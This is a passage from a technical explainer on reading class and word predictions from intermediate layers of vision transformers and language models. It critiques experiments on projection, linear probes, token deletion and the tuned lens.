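The last row assumes a probe that maximises its margin and therefore uses axes 2 and 3 equally. Removing its direction turns (0, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0), which leaves both networks with nothing to copy. A researcher who ran only that test would correctly conclude that both networks need something along the probe's direction, but would miss that they use different parts of it. In a network this small, reading the weights of the copying layer would also show this difference.

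The tie under projection does not mean that the class is missing or that the network will ignore it. *PatchLens* makes the same point about language models, where later layers may rely on information that never appears among the top-ranked words. Direct logit attribution would not locate the class any better in this example, because it would assign the entire logit to the copying layer even though an earlier layer had already separated A from B.

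## What projection showed about vision transformers

In 2023 Vilas and colleagues used seven vision transformers to test whether the output matrix gives meaningful scores for image tokens. Most of their images came from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of the labelled objects. They randomly chose five validation images per class and projected the tokens after every block.

In the last block of ViT-B/32, a Base model with patches 32 pixels wide, 60.73% of the image tokens ranked the correct class first. Random ordering would give 0.1%. These are the results for all seven networks, in per cent:

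| Network | What sets it apart | Image tokens with the correct class first | Pictures with at least one such token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks, 32-pixel patches | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
| MIIL | better labels in early training | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
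| Refinement | extra module that aligns tokens with classes | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| GAP | averages its image tokens instead of using [CLS] | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |
| CIFAR100 | final training on CIFAR-100 | 90.35 | – | – |

The CIFAR100 figure is not comparable with the others because that network has 100 classes instead of 1,000, so random ordering would give 1%. The Refinement network's high score is partly due to its extra module, which is designed to align tokens with classes.

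The share of correct tokens is also a poor guide to accuracy. MIIL's share is 11 points higher than ViT-B/16's, but its accuracy is only 0.6 points higher. The GAP network has the lowest share and still classifies 84.13% of pictures correctly. Apart from normalisation, the network's score for a class is the average of that class's scores over all image tokens, so *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) can use the classifier's weights to draw a heat map of the evidence for a class. If zebra scores 6 points higher than horse in one token and 1 point lower in two others, its average over the three is 1.3 points higher, although it scores higher in only one of them.

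In the networks that classify from [CLS], the image tokens output by the last block are produced too late to affect the answer. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) adds that these tokens receive no gradient from the training loss. They may come to resemble the class prototypes because the last MLP applies the same weights to every token, and training adjusts those weights to move [CLS] towards the right prototype. The 60.73% therefore shows that the class can be decoded from these tokens with the output matrix, even though they played no part in the network's decision.

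### One correct token among many

In ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for at least one image token in 95.58% of pictures, while the network classified 81.71% of pictures correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that some tokens hold information about the correct class even when the network gets the picture wrong. The figures support this, because the gap of 13.87 points means at least three quarters of the misclassified pictures had such a token.

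But the network gives one answer per picture, while its image tokens give up to 49, one for each 32-pixel patch of a 224-pixel picture. If different tokens rank zebra, horse, impala and hay first, the picture counts as a success when its label is any of the four. Someone who didn't know the label could not tell which token to trust. Luck alone cannot explain the result, because 49 independent random rankings would put the correct class first at least once in only about 5% of pictures. A fairer test would give the network as many guesses as its tokens have different top-ranked classes.

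The GAP network has the smallest share of correct tokens but the largest share of pictures with at least one correct token.

### From early blocks to late ones

Vilas and colleagues also measured class identifiability at each block. This score equals 1 when the correct class ranks first. Its mean rose with depth in all seven networks, for both image tokens and [CLS]. Scores varied more for image tokens, partly depending on what the patch showed. In ViT-B/32, tokens on the labelled object reached high scores earlier than tokens on the background. By the last block, the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens.

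A patch of grass can end up with a high zebra score for two reasons. Attention may have copied information from the zebra's patches, or the zebra prototype may itself respond to grass. To separate these explanations, Vilas and colleagues deleted one group of tokens from the input of ViT-B/32 and measured the other group in the last block:

| Tokens measured | All tokens present | Other group deleted |
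|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Both groups lost a lot, so each normally uses information from the other. The 38.68% figure is more surprising because it suggests that the network can often identify an object's class from its surroundings. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class prototypes include typical context.

Some of the object may have remained in the picture, however, because square patches do not follow its outline. Schaffer and colleagues, for example, count a patch as object only if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline, which leaves pieces of the object in the background group. The shape of the gap left by the deleted tokens could also reveal the class. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so the network could in principle detect a zebra-shaped hole. Covering the object with a plain rectangle would hide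 both its edges and its shape.

The two drops, of 27 and 18 points, also don't show that object tokens depend more on the background than background tokens depend on the object. If the object fills less than half of a picture, deleting the background removes more tokens than deleting the object does.

### What happens without attention

In another experiment on ViT-B/32, Vilas and colleagues set all attention weights between different image tokens to zero. The share of last-block image tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level. When they instead cut attention between the image tokens and [CLS], the share did not change. They conclude that image tokens need information from one another, but not from [CLS], to build a class representation.

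The fall to 0.12% is hard to interpret because the cut puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. A token's attention weights normally add up to 1. If they were spread evenly over the 49 image tokens and [CLS], each weight would be 0.02, and the cut would leave a token with only two of them, one for itself and one for [CLS]. Unless the researchers rescaled those weights, their total would fall to 0.04. Every block repeats this disturbance and passes its effects on to the next.

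The tokens could still exchange information through [CLS]. Yet the correct class ranked first for almost none of them, even those whose own patch might have been enough to identify it, such as one full of stripes. The network may never have learned to classify from a single patch, or the cut may have damaged the processing within each token. Replacing the missing contributions with their averages over many images would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the image-specific information while keeping the hidden states closer to normal.

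The result for [CLS] is easier to interpret, because the tokens did not depend on a connection if cutting it leaves the scores unchanged, however unusual the cut was.

### Reading classes from the weights

The experiments so far project hidden states, which depend on the picture. Vilas and colleagues also projected weights, specifically the values that a layer adds when their keys match. An attention layer has keys and values, as an MLP does, with 768 values in a Base model. But its keys can also match patterns in other tokens, so it can add a "zebra" value to a patch of grass because of stripes elsewhere in the picture.

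To compare values with class prototypes, they scaled both to length 1 and took their dot product, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each class, they kept the highest result among all the values in a layer and called it the *class-value agreement* score. If the highest-scoring value in an MLP scores 0.6 with the zebra prototype, zebra gets 0.6 for that layer, however low the other 3,071 values score.

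In the deeper blocks of most of the networks, the scores were significantly higher than in a network with random weights, and they peaked higher in MLPs than in attention layers. MLPs have a slight advantage in peak score because they have four times as many values. In 768 dimensions, the best of 3,072 random directions scores about 0.13 on average, compared with about 0.12 for the best of 768.

Some values promote groups of related classes. One in the 11th MLP of ViT-B/32 promotes rackets and several kinds of ball, and another promotes strawberries, pineapples, bananas and trays. In ViT-B/16, one value most strongly promotes guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran. Vilas and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they show that such values exist but not how common they are.

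To see which values the networks use on actual pictures, Vilas and colleagues took the five most active keys for each token and checked whether the correct class was among the five classes that their values promote most. The *key-value agreement rate* is the share of tokens for which it was. In early blocks, the rate was higher for attention layers than for MLPs. It peaked for MLPs in the blocks just before the last ones and for attention layers in the last blocks, where the peak was generally higher.

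In all the networks except GAP, the agreement rate in the late MLPs was significantly higher for pictures that the network classified correctly. Vilas and colleagues suggest from this that the mechanism affects performance. But a clear, typical picture of a zebra could raise both the agreement rate and the chance of a correct answer, so the comparison does not show that one causes the other. Switching off the matching values and rerunning the network would test that directly.

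### Attention first, MLPs later

Vilas and colleagues inferred from these measurements that attention layers make weak updates towards the correct class that start early and reach many tokens, while MLPs make stronger updates to fewer tokens, mostly in the blocks just before the last.

Another analysis compared the top-ranked class in each layer's output with the top-ranked class in the residual stream after that output was added. In early blocks, the stream's top class usually differed from both the layers' top classes and its own previous one, so it emerged only from the sum. In later blocks, the stream's top class matched those of individual layers more often. The influence of MLPs peaked in block 11 of 12 in the Base models that use [CLS], and in the last block of the GAP network.

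The architecture explains this difference well. In a network that classifies from [CLS], block 11 is the last block whose MLP can contribute through the image tokens, because an attention layer still has to carry its output into [CLS]. In the GAP network, the image tokens themselves go into the final average, so the last MLP can still affect the answer through them. (The last MLP of the other networks also affects the answer, but only through the [CLS] token.)

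The GAP network does not fit this account, because its values showed little agreement with the class prototypes and it made limited use of matching keys and values. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the network spreads each class over many values. If so, a search for the single best value would miss these values, even though their sum points towards the class.

Another of their measures probably understates the early contribution of the MLPs. For each layer, they counted the tokens for which

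e_correct · (layer's output) > e_correct · (layer's input)

where e_correct is the correct class's row of the output matrix. MLPs scored below chance on this outside the late blocks. But a layer's output is added to its input, so any positive output raises the logit of the correct class. If the zebra logit is 2.4 and an MLP adds 1.6, the logit rises to 4.0, yet the layer fails this test because 1.6 is less than 2.4. A better test would be whether the MLP adds more to zebra than to its closest rivals.

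### Networks that score the background higher

Schaffer and colleagues tested how widely the link between image tokens and classes holds, using 25 vision transformers that classify ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they averaged the logit of the correct class separately over the object tokens and the background tokens, then counted the pictures in which the object had the higher average. For most networks they used the second-to-last layer, whose image tokens can still influence [CLS].

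| Network | Object scores higher than background (% of pictures) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 91.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.8 | 93.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.5 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B/32, trained with SAM | 14.4 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4 | 92.4 |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 4.1 | 78.9 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |

In 19 of the 25 networks, the object scored higher than its surroundings in at least two thirds of the pictures. In ViT-B/16 this pattern grew stronger with depth, in line with the 2023 results. The last four networks in the table showed the reverse: in a typical picture of an elephant, they give the surroundings a higher elephant score than the elephant. Two of them were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The other two are small models from DeiT, a family designed to learn from less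 data. These four networks still classify well, so a heat map of projected scores can highlight the surroundings instead of the object even in a network that works.

These results do not directly contradict the identifiability scores. Schaffer and colleagues compare one class's logit across locations, while identifiability compares all the classes within one token. The correct class can have the highest logit in a token even when all of that token's logits are low.

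They also repeated the test on the last layer of the 17 networks whose image tokens receive no gradient there. All 17 showed the same pattern as they had one layer earlier. So the missing gradient does not by itself make the last layer's tokens unreadable, which is some reassurance about the 2023 figures.

Training for accuracy does not determine whether a transformer's object tokens score higher or lower than its background tokens. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small networks on artificial pictures, changing only the random seed could reverse the pattern. They also proved that a toy transformer can produce exactly the same class scores from [CLS] in either case.

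### Earlier answers on blurred pictures

Researchers can also use projection to compare two versions of the same network. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a ViT-B/16, each on 10,000 pictures damaged by either blur or random noise at one of three strengths. On new blurred pictures, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original to 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. Training on one type of damage did not help with the other.

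On the most heavily damaged pictures, projecting [CLS] onto the output classes after each block showed that all versions gave the correct class about the same probability in the early layers. In the middle to late layers, the copies trained on the strongest damage tended to give it a higher probability than the other versions did. The correct class also first became the most probable at an earlier layer, on average, in the retrained copies. This shift appeared on both blurred and noisy pictures but was smaller on noisy ones.

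However, the average includes only pictures for which the correct class ranks first at some layer, and these pictures may differ between versions of the network. Suppose two pictures count for the original network, and the correct class reaches first place at block 8 in one and block 11 in the other, for an average of 9.5. If retraining leaves both unchanged but adds a third picture at block 6, the average falls to 8.3. The added pictures could also be difficult ones that push the average later, so the selection could hide a real shift or create a false one. Comparing only the pictures that count for both versions would avoid the problem.

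The shift could also come from the output matrix. If the extra training changed the matrix along with the rest of the network, the same [CLS] state could score differently before and after training. Swapping the matrices between the two versions would show how much of the shift comes from the hidden states.

### First appearance and lasting commitment

Because a class can lose the lead again, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses a stricter measure called *stabilization depth*. If ŷ(k) is the class that ranks first at layer k, then

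stabilization depth = the smallest l for which ŷ(k) = ŷ(last) at every layer k from l onwards

Suppose the correct class is zebra, and it is the top prediction at block 7 of 12, replaced by horse in blocks 8 to 10, and on top again in blocks 11 and 12. The correct class first appears at block 7, but the prediction stabilises only at block 11. If horse had remained the top prediction to the end, Gao and colleagues would still count block 7 as the first appearance of the correct class, although the network's answer would be wrong.

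In the tabular models, most predictions settled early, but more than a quarter either settled later or changed along the way. Some reached the final class, left it and came back. The block where a prediction stabilises is therefore a better measure of when a network's prediction settles than the block where the final class first appears, but it describes only the ranking in an undisturbed run. A prediction that has stabilised at block 8 might still change if someone altered the hidden state at block 10.

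An average layer can also hide large differences between objects. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies projection to a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and scores words instead of image classes. In its example, the image tokens on a plate are uninformative in the early layers, and "plate", "white" and "round" rank highly only from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the right word is among the top-ranked in the earliest layers, and the attributes "red" and "glass" appear later. The image tokens in this model cannot receive information from the question, so these differences come from the picture alone.

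## Probes and projection tested on the same network

A fair comparison of probes and projection needs a single network and some test of what that network relies on. Vilas and colleagues compared them on ViT-B/32 by deleting image tokens in an order set by each method and measuring how quickly the network's accuracy fell. Only projection seemed to find the tokens that mattered. But the two conditions differed in more than the choice between a probe and the output matrix.

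### Deleting tokens in order of importance

If a score reflects what the network relies on, deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first should do little harm for a long time, and deleting the highest-scoring ones first should ruin accuracy early. The area under the accuracy curve turns each run into one number, which is the average accuracy over the course of the deletion. Here are two runs with invented accuracies, in per cent:

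| Share of tokens deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | 80 | 80 | 78 | 60 | 0 | 64.5 |
| Most important first | 80 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 25.0 |

A good ranking makes the first area large and the second small.

For the projection side, Vilas and colleagues projected the [CLS] token at each block and computed the cross-entropy for a chosen class c:

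ℓ_b = cross-entropy(E · x_cls(b), c)

They then calculated how this loss would change if [CLS] gave slightly more attention weight to a particular image token. The importance of token n is

−Σ ∂ℓ_b / ∂a(b, h, n)

where a(b, h, n) is the attention weight from [CLS] to token n in head h of block b, and the sum runs over all blocks and heads. The minus sign gives high scores to tokens that would lower the loss.

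They first compared this ranking with an established method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021. The areas, in per cent, were:

| Ranking | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 84.54 | 39.29 |
| Gradient of the projected loss | 83.63 | 41.28 |

The older method did slightly better in both directions, though Vilas and colleagues reasonably call the results similar. Their ranking clearly did better than a random order. Removing up to 60% of the tokens, starting with the least important, maintained or improved the network's accuracy.

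Vilas and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe for each token position and layer, using ten pictures per class. They scored each token by how high its probe ranked the correct class, then repeated the two deletion runs. In some inner layers the probes classified more accurately than projection did, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens the network's classification depended on. They conclude that probes can pick up features the network does not use, which fits what Ravichander and colleagues had found in language networks.

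### Two changes at once

The experiment changed both the classifier and the rule for scoring tokens. Only two of the four possible combinations went through the deletion test:

| Classifier | Rank of the correct class in the token itself | Effect of attention to the token on the [CLS] loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | tested | not tested |
| Output matrix E | not tested | tested |

The gradient rule measures an effect on [CLS], which the network uses to classify. The rank rule depends only on the image token itself, whether or not anything in it reaches [CLS]. The gradient rule might therefore have won even with probes in place of E, and projection might have lost if it had used ranks. In the last block of ViT-B/32, the correct class ranks first under E for about 30 of the 49 image tokens. These tokens would all tie, so ranks from that block could not determine which of them to delete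 first.

The gradient ranking may also depend little on the projection of earlier blocks. In the last block, E · x_cls is the network's actual output, so that block's term is an ordinary gradient of the network's loss. If that term dominates the sum, the ranking would be much the same without projecting intermediate states. Repeating the test without the last block would show whether the earlier projections matter.

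The two methods also differ in how the scores from 12 layers became one ranking. The gradients are summed over blocks, but the paper does not explain how the probes' ranks were combined, or whether only a single layer was used. The code's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists a probing script that handles one layer per run.

### Ten pictures per class

The network learned E from the full ImageNet training set, which has roughly 1,300 pictures per class, while each probe had only ten per class. In some of the ten zebra pictures, for example, the patch at the probe's position may show only grass or sky. With so few examples, the probe's scores are noisy and rank tokens poorly, even when the network uses the underlying information.

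E is itself a linear classifier, so the best possible linear probe on a layer is at least as accurate as projection there, provided both receive the same normalised hidden states. If projection beat a probe at any layer, training had not found the best probe for that layer. The shortage of data makes it more impressive that the probes were more accurate than projection in some inner layers, but it weakens the finding that their scores did not predict importance.

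### What deletion measures

The area of 83.63% is higher than the network's 81.71% accuracy on complete pictures. If both figures are on the same scale, deleting tokens must have corrected some of the network's mistakes. This could happen if the ranking used the correct label. In one of Vilas and colleagues' examples, ViT-B/32 classifies a picture of an impala as an ibex. With "impala" as the chosen class, tokens that favour "ibex" get low scores and are deleted first. Deleting them may change the answer to "impala" and raise accuracy, even though they led to the network's original answer.

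The paper's description of the deletion test does not say which class was used to rank the tokens, though its notation suggests the correct one. The probe ranking also used the correct label, so this choice need not favour either method. However, the test then measured which tokens support the correct answer. Finding the tokens behind the network's own answer would require ranking them for the predicted class and counting how often that prediction changes when tokens are deleted.

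The deletion experiment also cannot show which layer decides on a class, whichever ranking does better. If Vilas and colleagues deleted tokens at the input, as they did in their experiment on context, then a deleted token was missing from every block. But a score from block 8 describes a hidden state that already contains information from other patches. In Huang and Chang's counting network, the token of an unchanged square came to contain information about a shape elsewhere in the picture. Deleting a patch of grass at the input tests what the grass contributed to the whole computation, and its token may have held quite different information by block 8.

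### What a fairer test would hold fixed

A fairer test would use both methods to score the same tokens at the same block, for the same class and by the same rule. For a zebra picture that the network classifies correctly, a researcher could take each image token after block 8 and compute zebra's lead over the highest-scoring other class, once with E and once with a probe. The researcher would then replace each token in turn, at that block only, with the token at the same position in a matching picture without the zebra. The better method would be the one whose leads more accurately predict how far each replacement reduces zebra's final lead.

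The training data should match as well. One option is to train the probes on the full ImageNet training set. Another is to make a low-data version of E by fitting a new classifier to the final [CLS] state with ten pictures per class, then applying it unchanged to all the other tokens. If this classifier predicted the effects of swaps better than ordinary ten-picture probes did, the advantage would come from using the network's output directions, not from the amount of data.

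E is also the same for every token, whereas a separate probe was trained for each position. A single probe per block, trained on all 49 positions, would have 490 image tokens per class to train on instead of ten, although tokens from the same image are not independent examples.

The result also needs checking on other networks. Schaffer and colleagues found that in DeiT-S/16, the correct class scored higher on the background than on the object in nearly all pictures, so a ranking by projected score might perform much worse on that network than on ViT-B/32.

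### Comparing the costs

The experiment on ViT-B/32 roughly indicates how much less computation projection needs than probes. The README refers to a version of ImageNet-S with 919 classes. With five test pictures per class, projection requires one pass of 4,595 pictures through the network and a multiplication by E.

Training the probes takes another 9,190 pictures. ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens and 12 blocks, so one probe for each token in each block makes 600 probes. Each has about 700,000 weights, for a total of about 420 million, nearly five times as many as the network itself. A single pass over the pictures can supply the training data for all 600 probes, but saving that data at standard precision takes about 17 gigabytes. Vilas and colleagues add that projection remains usable when a researcher has too little data or computing power to train extra models.

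These figures make the difference look somewhat larger than it is. Sharing one probe across positions would reduce the 600 classifiers to 12. And the gradient ranking in the deletion test requires computing gradients at each block as well as running a forward pass.

### Three readings of the same [CLS] token

*Lab Note* (2026), an informal write-up of experiments on vision transformers, compares probes and projection with an intervention at individual layers. On a ViT-B/16, probes fitted to the [CLS] token at each layer were substantially more accurate than the network's final classifier applied to the same states. At layer 5, the final classifier was right about 10% of the time, but class identifiability was about 0.95, meaning that an average of about 50 classes ranked above the correct one. Projection therefore looks less successful at layer 5 when measured by accuracy than when measured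 by rank.

To test whether the network used the early information, the experimenter took batches of 128 images, shuffled their [CLS] tokens at one layer and ran the remaining layers. Most images therefore went through those layers with a [CLS] token from an image of another class. Accuracy fell only when the tokens were shuffled in the last layers.

The same pattern appeared in three other models. Two of them, DeiT and DINOv2, also classify from tokens other than [CLS], so the experimenter repeated the test with those sources switched off. In a fifth model, CLIP, the classifier used only the image tokens, and shuffling [CLS] never had much effect.

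*Lab Note* concludes that the network never uses the early information in [CLS]. The test supports only the weaker claim that later layers can do without it. They can refill [CLS] from the image tokens, and in an undisturbed run the early contents may still contribute. Still, shuffling is a demanding test, because it gives [CLS] evidence for a wrong class, which the later layers evidently overcame. For layer 5, the low accuracy of projection was a better guide to the outcome than the probe's higher accuracy, but the identifiability of 0.95 was not.

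### When a high or low score is informative

The logit lens is the language-model form of projection. Kongmanee (2025) argues in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that a high logit-lens score is more informative than high probe accuracy, because a probe can succeed too easily. If the logit lens gives the right answer, the layer encodes that answer along a direction the output step already uses. A probe may still succeed on a layer with a low logit-lens score.

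This is partly because E is itself one possible linear probe on the normalised states. Successful projection therefore shows both alignment and linear readability, while a successful probe shows only linear readability. If a well-trained linear probe fails, projection must fail too, so a low probe score rules out more than a low projection score does.

Kongmanee also cites experiments in which researchers used internal representations to control a network's output. However, a high projection score is not evidence of such control, since image tokens after the last block of ViT-B/32 score high without affecting the output.

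### How much information survives projection

One might hope that projection filters out whatever the network ignores. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much information different readings retain in three vision-language models. They showed each model a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, with a one-word reply. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from three sources:

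- the full hidden states;
- the scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, which they obtained with a tuned lens;
- the highest logits at the final layer.

These are the results of linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B for computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last gives the average error in the number of background objects.

| Source | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Error in background count |
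|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Full hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "No" scores at every layer | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| "Yes" and "No" scores at the final layer | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top final logits, same quantity of numbers as the scores at every layer | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |

Two scores per layer thus retain a good deal about the object, and something about its surroundings. The filter is not useless, however. On four properties of the background objects, probes scored between 0.65 and 0.87 with the full hidden state, but between 0.50 and 0.63 with the "Yes" and "No" scores at every layer, where 0.50 is chance. (The first range also shows that the paper goes too far when it describes nearly all information in the hidden states as recoverable with near-ceiling accuracy.)

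Some of the surviving information may be relevant to the answer. A small object is harder to detect, so the model's score for "Yes" may depend on size even if the question doesn't mention it. But the final logits also revealed properties of the object that the question didn't mention, though less accurately than those it did.

For an image classifier with many classes, projection need not discard anything. If no column of a Base model's output matrix is a combination of the others, the 1,000 class scores determine all 768 numbers of the hidden state, and a linear probe W on the hidden state has an exact equivalent on the scores:

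W x = (W E⁺)(E x)

where E⁺ is the matrix that undoes the multiplication by E. Anything a linear probe can read from the hidden state, including the grass behind the zebra, it could then also read from the full list of class scores. What makes projection selective is that researchers usually look only at the top class or the rank of the correct one.

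## Where direct projection misreads a layer

When a researcher multiplies the [CLS] state after block 6 by the output matrix, blocks 7 to 12 drop out of the calculation. If h is that state, the network's own logits are

E · LN(h + everything that blocks 7 to 12 add)

and class projection sets those additions to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens in these terms and point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. The later blocks may move class information onto directions that E can read, or they may take the lead away from the class that has it.

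### Classes stored along other directions

Suppose the zebra and horse rows of E use only the first number of a hidden state, but block 6 stores the difference between the two animals in the second. Zebra pictures then have the state (0, 1) and horse pictures (0, −1), so projection gives a tie. If block 7 adds (1, −1) to the zebra state and (−1, 1) to the horse state, they become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and projection separates them. A linear probe could separate them at both depths, because block 7 only rotates the states by a quarter turn. As in the earlier example of two tiny networks, the tie doesn't show whether the network will use the information.

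Belrose and colleagues call such changes *representational drift*. They measured it in the language model Pythia 12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The matrices became less similar the further apart two layers were, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. Neighbouring layers still had much in common, and in the smaller Pythia 6.9B, deleting any single layer except the first barely increased the loss.

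They also repeated the gradient test of Jastrzębski and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B. Each layer's addition pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time, so layers tend to improve the projected answer. But the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, where 1 would be perfect alignment, so at most 0.25% (0.05 squared) of an addition's squared length lay along the gradient. Almost all of what a layer adds therefore does little to improve the projected answer directly, and some of it may matter only after later layers have processed it.

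In some language models, the logit lens hardly works. On an example text, Belrose and colleagues got no plausible words from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked word in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just received. This error may come from using the same matrix for input and output, in which case vision transformers should not have it.

### Scale, outliers and constant additions

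Without the final normalisation, a class's probability may rise with depth only because the hidden states get larger. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, a hidden state ten times as large would raise zebra's probability from 0.84 to almost exactly 1 without changing the ranking.

Normalisation removes differences in overall scale, but it is sensitive to outliers. If one of the 768 numbers in a [CLS] state is 1,000 and the others are around 1, the standard deviation of all 768 is about 36. Dividing by it shrinks a stripes signal of 1 to less than 0.03, while the outlier becomes about 28, a value that may be much the same for every picture. If a later block cancels the outlier, it distorts projection at the earlier depth without affecting the network's own output step. Layer 4 of Pythia 12B adds two outlier dimensions of this kind, and they dominate the covariance of the layers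 that follow.

Later layers may also add a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the picture. Suppose zebra leads horse by 4 to 2 after block 6, but the remaining blocks always add 3 to the horse score and nothing to the zebra score. The network then outputs "horse" by 5 to 4, because zebra needed a lead of more than 3 at block 6.

Belrose and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by averaging the logit lens's word probabilities over a large sample of text and comparing them with the model's own averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. It would be easy to test an image classifier the same way, by averaging the class probabilities at each block over a balanced set of pictures and looking for classes that get far more or less probability than they do in the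 model's final output.

### A trained correction for each layer

The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced to deal with these problems, corrects a hidden state before applying the output step:

tuned lens scores = E · LN(A h + b)

Each layer has its own A and b. For a Base vision transformer, A would be a 768 × 768 matrix that can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and b would be a list of 768 numbers that represents what the later layers add on average. In the quarter-turn example, A would perform that turn, and E would then separate zebras from horses at block 6. Before training, A leaves the state unchanged and b is zero, so the tuned lens starts out the same as the logit lens.

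Training adjusts A and b but leaves E and the rest of the network frozen. It minimises the average *KL divergence* between the network's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p_c · log₂(p_c / q_c)

where the sum runs over all classes c. If the network gives zebra, horse and impala probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the lens gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.38 bits. It is zero only if the two agree exactly. The procedure needs no labels, and Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of lenses for a language model in under an hour on eight graphics processors.

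They tested the method on several families of language models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and it predicted the next word better across the board. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives layer-by-layer figures for a 12-layer language model. They show how often, in per cent, the correct next word ranked first:

| Layer, counting from 0 | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
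|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The correction raises accuracy by 5 to 8 points at most layers and has no effect at the last, where both lenses give the model's own output. The overall pattern changes little, since accuracy passes half its final value at layer 8 with the logit lens and layer 7 with the tuned lens.

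The choice of lens can matter more for finding the layer at which a model settles on its answer to a particular example. Belrose and colleagues compared this layer in Pythia 12B with the point in training at which the model had settled on its answer. One would expect harder examples to settle late on both measures. On QQP, a duplicate-question task, the rank correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. The logit lens thus made examples that the model learned late seem to settle in early layers. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks, and the logit lens did on the other three.

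### Correct answers that later layers replace

Even with a tuned lens, the word ranked first at one layer may not be the model's final answer. In the data from *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens ranked the correct word first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final answer was correct for only 39%. The correct word therefore reached first place and later lost it for at least 8% of tokens, or about one in six of those for which it ever ranked first. Some of these first-place rankings were probably due to chance, since each token had 13 readings, including one before the first layer.

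Misleading prompts can produce the same pattern across a whole task. Belrose and colleagues gave three language models worked examples with wrong answers. Accuracy on new questions peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance by the last layer. This repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues, who had found the effect in other models with the logit lens.

The top-ranked word may also differ from the one that a hidden state leads the model to output. *PatchLens* gives a single example, in which projecting the layer-20 state for "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into a sentence about the location of the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", not "France".

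### Whether the network depends on the same directions

Belrose and colleagues went further than most probing studies and tested whether the tuned lens relies on directions that the model itself uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the direction that matters most to the lens. To measure this, replace each hidden state's component along a direction with its average over the data, and see how far the lens's output changes.
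2. Find the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and continue in the same way.
3. Make the same replacements in the model, run its remaining layers, and measure how far its output changes.

The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction with a large effect on the lens had a small effect on the model.

Another test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the components along the lens's ten most important directions with those from a different text. It then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's word probabilities. These changes were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

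This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy, but it supports a limited claim. The model was also sensitive to directions that had almost no effect on the lens. And if both depend on a direction that carries stripes, the lens may be converting stripes into an answer of "zebra" when the network has not yet done so at that layer.

### Between a probe and a projection

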